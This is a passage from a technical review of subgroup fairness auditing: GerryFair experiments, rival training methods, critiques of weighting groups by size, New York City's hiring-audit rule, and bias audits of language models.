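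| Dataset and prediction | Records | Protected attributes | Convergence of the subgroup algorithm | Subgroup fairness after marginal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime: high violent crime | 1,994 | 18 | Within thousands of rounds | Much worse |
| Law School: passing the bar exam | 2,053 | 4 | Within thousands of rounds | Nearly as good |
| Adult: income of at least $50,000 | 2,021 | 3 | None after about 180,000 rounds | Much worse |
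| Student: course performance | 396 | 5 | Weaker than on the first two | Much worse |

On the Student data, the subgroup algorithm reduced the highest measured score to zero and raised the error by 2 percentage points. Marginal training never got that score below 0.002, and at that level its error was more than 3 points higher than without constraints. A developer can't tell from the number of protected attributes whether marginal training will be enough. It was enough on Law School, which has few protected attributes, but Adult has even fewer and shows a large gap.

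On Adult, the error was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds, and a looser tolerance did not reliably give a lower error. Kearns and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect regression heuristics. A developer can still take any mixture from the run and judge it by its measured error and score. The heuristics also explain why a few classifiers trained for marginal fairness slightly beat the subgroup algorithm on subgroup fairness at the same error, which could not happen with perfect oracles.

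These results come only from linear classifiers, trained on small datasets (Kearns and colleagues had cut Law School and Adult down to balance the labels). As with the audits, all figures are for the training data. Kearns and colleagues also used that data to select the best mixtures from many thousands, which makes the trade-off look better than it would on new data. They did not measure how much better.

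### Checking the Auditor by brute force

An Auditor that misses an unfairly treated group never penalizes the classifier for it, so the trained classifiers could be less fair than they appear. To test this, Kearns and colleagues repeated the Communities and Crime experiment with only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents. The algorithm still used its regression Auditor, with a tolerance of zero, while a brute-force search computed the score of every halfspace on a grid. Each of the two weights ran from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The grid has 400 groups, though some are identical because doubling both weights leaves a group unchanged.

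At the start, with no fairness constraint, the highest score was 0.028, and 61.25% of the groups scored above 0.02. The classifier wrongly predicted high crime more often for communities with many white and few Black residents, and less often for mostly Black communities. This pattern had reversed by round 7 and reversed again by round 13, as would happen if each correction overshot. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 the highest score of any group on the grid was below 0.0028, a tenth of its starting value.

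In this experiment, the regression Auditor did not miss a large disparity. But a check with two attributes can't show how much the Auditor misses with 18.

### Newer tests and rival methods

The 2018 algorithm is still available, as GerryFair, in the AIF360 toolkit. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes this version, which handles yes/no predictions on tabular data.

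The most direct test of GerryFair's Auditor is by Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026). *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* first compares the Auditor with a commercial integer-programming solver on five datasets from a 2018 US Census survey of California. Both methods examined the true labels rather than a classifier's decisions, in samples of 50,000 people. The solver consistently found halfspaces with notably higher scores, even when it had only five minutes. It had an advantage because it started from GerryFair's own answer or from a logistic regression, but the result still shows that GerryFair can pass a classifier as fair when a certificate of unfairness exists. The solver ran out of time before it could prove that its halfspaces were the worst, so GerryFair may miss even more unfairness.

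Němeček and colleagues then used the solver for training. It finds a linear classifier, and a second search looks for a group whose violation exceeds the tolerance. If there is one, the solver adds it as a strict constraint and finds a new classifier. This resembles the exchange between Learner and Auditor, but it produces a single classifier, and the solver can't accept a violation in return for better accuracy. The method never needed constraints for more than 47 groups, although the protected attributes in one dataset define 56 million conjunctions.

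With tolerances of 0.01 or 0.005 and 10,000 training records per dataset, the solver's classifiers were often at least as accurate as GerryFair's, and they kept unfairness within bounds more reliably. When trained against halfspaces, they usually met the tolerance on new data too. On the dataset about public health coverage, GerryFair had lower accuracy and exceeded the tolerance even on its own training data, although the test measured unfairness only over conjunctions, a narrower class than the halfspaces it trains on. The comparison stopped GerryFair after at most 2,880 rounds to match the solver's four-hour limit, while the 2018 runs on Communities and Crime took 6,000 to 8,000 rounds to settle. Some of GerryFair's failures may therefore reflect slow convergence, but the solver is still the better choice for a developer with a fixed amount of time.

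Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a milder result in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*. Their method, DRAF, trains a classifier against one adversary that looks for differences in the classifier's outputs across all sufficiently large groups, including those defined by a single attribute. On held-out data, DRAF performed about as well as GerryFair on Adult and a Dutch census dataset. On Communities and Crime, it did better on marginal fairness, but Kim and colleagues claim no advantage there on subgroup fairness.

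That comparison is weak evidence about the original game. The existing code doesn't support statistical parity, so Kim and colleagues wrote their own version, which uses gradient descent and considers only groups that specify a value for every protected attribute. With 18 yes/no attributes, the Communities data contain 1,180 such groups, and 1,175 of them each hold at most 1% of the records. Because the score weights a gap by the group's share, none of those 1,175 can score above 0.01, so the penalty hardly affects them. The original algorithm searches over halfspaces, which include large groups and every group defined by a single attribute, so it is designed to control the marginal unfairness that this version missed.

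Small groups also cause a problem in training, because a measured disparity may be due to chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces SAFER, a method that mainly penalizes the part of a disparity that exceeds what sampling noise could explain. One test used 500 training records of German credit applicants, divided into 32 groups of about 16 people, where almost no disparity was statistically certain. SAFER kept its log loss (a measure of prediction error) at about 0.53 even under a strong fairness penalty. Without the noise threshold, the same method also penalized differences that may have been due to chance, and its log loss rose to about 0.69, the score of a model that gives everyone a 50% chance.

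*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* does not test GerryFair. The unfairness score already offers some protection against this kind of overfitting because it gives small groups little weight, but this weighting discounts real gaps as much as chance ones. SAFER can distinguish the two only with enough data, and when the sample can't confirm a small group's real disparity, SAFER largely leaves it in place.

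## What a passed audit shows, and what follows for auditing AI systems

A classifier can pass an audit and still be unfair to small groups, even when the search for an unfair group is perfect, because the score weights each gap by the group's share of the population. Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that with a tolerance of γ = 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection. The classifier could misclassify every member of the group and no one else, and still pass. Disadvantaged groups are often small, and datasets tend to underrepresent them.

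Himmelreich and colleagues also object that the weighting discourages data collection. Suppose a model is right about 15% of a minority and 85% of people overall. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the minority's score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, and the model passes at γ = 0.01. If the auditor then collects more data on the minority until it makes up 20%, the score is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014), and the same model fails. Overall accuracy would fall as the minority's share grew, so the score would actually be nearer 0.11. The objection is weaker against the original definition, where α is the group's share of the population, not the dataset, so a larger random sample leaves it unchanged. The problem arises when an auditor treats a skewed dataset as if it were the population.

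Kearns and colleagues weight by size because small groups are hard to estimate. For a group that makes up a fraction α of the population, an error of ε in the score becomes an error of ε/α in the gap. If an auditor knows α and estimates every score to within 0.005, the gap is accurate to within 1 percentage point for a group that is half the population, 5 points for a tenth, and 50 points for a hundredth, which is too imprecise to be useful. Measuring the gap for a 1% group to within 10 points takes about 100 of its members, which requires a random sample of about 10,000 people. An auditor who can recruit members of the group directly needs only those 100. Weighting by size is therefore reasonable given the limits of random samples, but it poorly reflects what small groups are owed.

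### Dropping the weight

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) uses ratios instead of weighted gaps. Its standard, differential fairness, covers every pair of attribute combinations, such as Black women and white men. For each possible decision, the ratio of the two groups' probabilities of receiving it must lie between e^−ε and e^ε, where ε now measures unfairness, not sampling error. This extends the 80% rule in US employment regulations, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to ε = 0.22.

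In their example, a classifier returns yes for 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. Under subgroup fairness, the minority's unfairness score is 0.175 if it makes up half the population but only 0.014 if it makes up 2%. Differential fairness gives ε = 2.08 in both cases. Limiting ε for every full combination of protected attributes also protects broader groups, such as all women, because a broad group's rate is an average of the rates of the combinations within it.

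Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that simply deleting the weight from the original definition would lose its guarantee that results on a sample carry over to the population. Ratios of small counts are also unstable. If one person in a group of twenty gets a yes, a second yes doubles the group's rate, and if nobody gets one, ε is infinite.

Himmelreich and colleagues instead take the uncertainty into account when deciding whether a model passes. They also require a minimum rather than equality, so the model must be accurate for at least a share c of every group. Their "optimist" presumes that the model meets this minimum until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" presumes that it does not. For a group of n people with measured accuracy m, the margin of error is 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n). The optimist fails the model only if m plus the margin is below c, and the pessimist passes it only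 if m minus the margin is above c. With c = 0.7, the formulas give these results.

| Group size | Optimist fails the model at | Pessimist passes the model at |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Below about 67.6% | Above about 72.3% |
| 20 | 10 correct or fewer | 17 correct or more |

For the group of twenty, the verdict depends on the starting presumption if the model gets 11 to 16 correct. The pessimist's test is especially hard to pass for small groups. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation would require 18 correct out of twenty. By the same calculation, no model could pass for a group of eight, because one with 70% accuracy would get all eight right about 6% of the time.

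The optimist's test has the opposite weakness, because it gives a model owner a reason not to collect data on a group that fares badly. Himmelreich and colleagues concede this, although in their experiments on standard fairness datasets the optimist's measure tended to rise with more training data. Both tests also allow inequality above the minimum, so a model with 75% accuracy for one large group and 99% for another passes. Both are also designed for one group at a time. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 combinations of six attributes that a European audit might have to cover. If the model's accuracy were exactly at the minimum for every group, a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly flag about 130 groups. They note that the tests need a correction for the number of groups tested.

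### Who chooses the groups

All these proposals take the list of attributes as given. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that anyone who seeks parity between subgroups faces a dilemma. They can keep splitting groups, but thirty yes/no attributes produce more than a billion combinations, many with no members. They can instead stop at groups large enough for statistical analysis, but Kong calls this another form of fairness gerrymandering, because the oppression at issue may be why a group is rare in the data.

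Bounding the richness of G answers part of this. An audit can cover a very large number of groups. By the Hoeffding calculation used earlier for twenty attributes, a sample of about 4,900 people is enough to estimate, to within 0.05, the share of the population that belongs to a group and gets a yes, for every one of a billion groups. No one has to keep splitting until each group is one person, either. But Kong's billion combinations do not overlap, so at most twenty can each hold 5% of the population, and the estimates give almost no information about the rest.

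The bound does not help an auditor choose which attributes to include. Kong's example is the airport body scanner, whose operator must select "male" or "female" before each scan. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, describes setting off an alarm whichever one the operator selects. An auditor whose data contain only those two values can't compute a false alarm rate for nonbinary travelers. Using only legally protected attributes does not solve this problem, because the law has been slow to recognize some attributes, such as gender identity.

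Kong's deeper objection is that equal rates can leave structural oppression in place. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy, a field with very few Black women. Admitting one-third of each group means ten men and one woman, which reproduces the imbalance. Kong thinks fairness may require admitting two of the women, or all three. If these are the only applicants, admitting all three women along with the ten men gives a score of 0.055, which violates parity at γ = 0.05. No choice of G can resolve this disagreement, because it is about what fairness means. An audit for parity can detect unequal treatment, but Kong is right that it does not explain the inequality or establish that equal rates are enough.

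### From the hardness theorem to AI audits

The theorem that auditing is as hard as agnostic learning might seem to imply that nobody can audit a complex AI system. It doesn't, because the difficulty comes from the richness of the group class. The auditor's table of attributes and decisions has the same form whether a short formula or a huge neural network made the decisions. With a dozen groups, the auditor can simply count. Conversely, a classifier that merely copies one unprotected attribute can be hard to audit over a rich class, if that attribute is related to the protected ones in an intricate way. (Both points are inferences from the theorem.)

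The hardness result is also a worst-case one, and ordinary learning methods can serve as auditors. This suggests that progress in machine learning should improve audits, because a method that better predicts decisions from protected attributes also finds groups with higher scores. The integer-programming solver, for example, found groups with worse violations than GerryFair did.

Finally, the theorem concerns an auditor who sees only decisions. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more, including a model's weights, its training data and the developer's internal evaluations. Their argument does not rely on the theorem. An AI system accepts far too many inputs to test them all, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them.

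A model can also reason differently about people to whom it gives the same decision. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both but counts debt more heavily against one. An audit of decisions finds no disparity. Access to the model's weights might expose the difference in reasoning, but the theorem leaves open whether such access would make it easier to search a rich class of groups for one that is treated unfairly.

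### What New York City requires

The best-known legal rule on such audits avoids the search problem by fixing a short list of groups. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a bias audit from the past year. For tools that select candidates, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate each category's selection rate and divide it by the highest category's rate, which gives the "impact ratio". The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the fourteen combinations of two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, so the audit checks more than marginal fairness.

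The rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants. The last column adds the unfairness score for statistical parity, calculated from the same figures.

| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Unfairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 1,181 | 47.0% | 0.979 | 0.0025 |
| White men | 412 | 52.2% | 1.000 | 0.0075 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 41.2% | 0.789 | 0.0004 |

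Which group is of most concern depends on the measure. Native American women have the lowest impact ratio of the fourteen combinations but one of the lowest unfairness scores. White men have the highest unfairness score because they are a large group with an above-average selection rate. The impact ratio for Native American women is also sensitive to a single decision. The tool selected seven of the seventeen, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

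In such cases, the rule lets the auditor omit the impact ratio of any category under 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the reason for the omission, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate. This is more transparent than a weighted score, which can hide a small group without anyone deciding to leave it out. But the rule sets no minimum impact ratio. It also does not cover age or disability, so older Black women could face a disparity that the required audit would not measure.

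### Auditing language models

With a language model, the auditor usually has to write the inputs as well as examine the answers. Comparing groups precisely takes many queries per group, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors pool their queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) addresses the same problem by choosing queries more efficiently.

Several studies of language models cite the 2018 paper, including *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) and *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025). Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, cite it to support the point that fairness to each group does not imply fairness to their combinations. They had fourteen models answer 82 questionnaire items about each of 10,000 invented Indian personas, and tested 738 pairs of identities, such as a caste with a religion.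 The hardness theorem is no obstacle here, since a computer can check 738 groups one at a time, but the researchers had difficulty deciding what to count as a finding.

Many audits flag a combination of identities if the model's answers about it are further from the average than its answers about either identity alone. Two biases can produce that result without interacting. If a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, it places a Muslim woman 5 points from the reference persona even if the two effects only add up. Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets with no interactions, and the usual criterion flagged an average of 66 pairs in each. A test that compares each combination with the sum of its separate effects flagged an average of 0.09 pairs. On the thirteen open models, the usual criterion flagged 7.1% of the pairs and the new test flagged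 3.0%. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation stood out in every model.

Those 66 flags are false only as evidence of an interaction. Subgroup fairness applies whether a group fares badly because two biases interact or because they add up, so an auditor who adopted the stricter test to reduce false alarms would discard some groups that subgroup fairness protects. The test also measures which traits the models attribute to people, not harm.

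### Choosing queries and keeping up with updates

Auditors who choose their queries can sometimes learn about disparities without learning much else about the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes a method in which each query contains one person from each group, and the model's owner reveals only the differences between the decisions. For two groups, the answer is −1, 0 or 1. The average of these answers over many pairs gives the gap between the groups' rates, however the auditor pairs people up.

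Measuring k groups directly to within ε takes on the order of k/ε² queries. The new method needs at most on the order of 1/ε, multiplied by a measure of how complex the comparisons can be. At ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400 and 1/ε is 20, so the new method needs far fewer queries if the comparisons are simple. A variant still works when the owner falsifies some answers to hide a disparity, as long as each answer is more likely to be true than false. But the method only measures disparities between disjoint groups listed in advance. It does not search for unlisted combinations, which the 2018 theorem shows to be hard.

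A pass also becomes outdated when the owner changes the model, and a thorough audit can take months. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider an owner who declares a class of models that might replace the current one. Using a sample of the current model's decisions, the auditor looks for one replacement with the same statistical parity gap, or for all of them. The sample size needed to find one grows with the SP dimension, which is unaffected by differences between models that do not change how they treat the groups, and is never larger than the VC dimension. If the class of replacements has infinite VC dimension, no auditor can guarantee finding one such replacement or finding all of them.

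A guarantee about a model's successors therefore depends on how varied the models can be, whereas an audit of one fixed model does not. Ajarra and Basu tested their method on two small datasets, one on criminal defendants and one on students, by replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 samples, their estimates of the gap between two groups were off by about 0.02 and 0.01. They suggest applying the method to language models, which change often, but leave that to future work.
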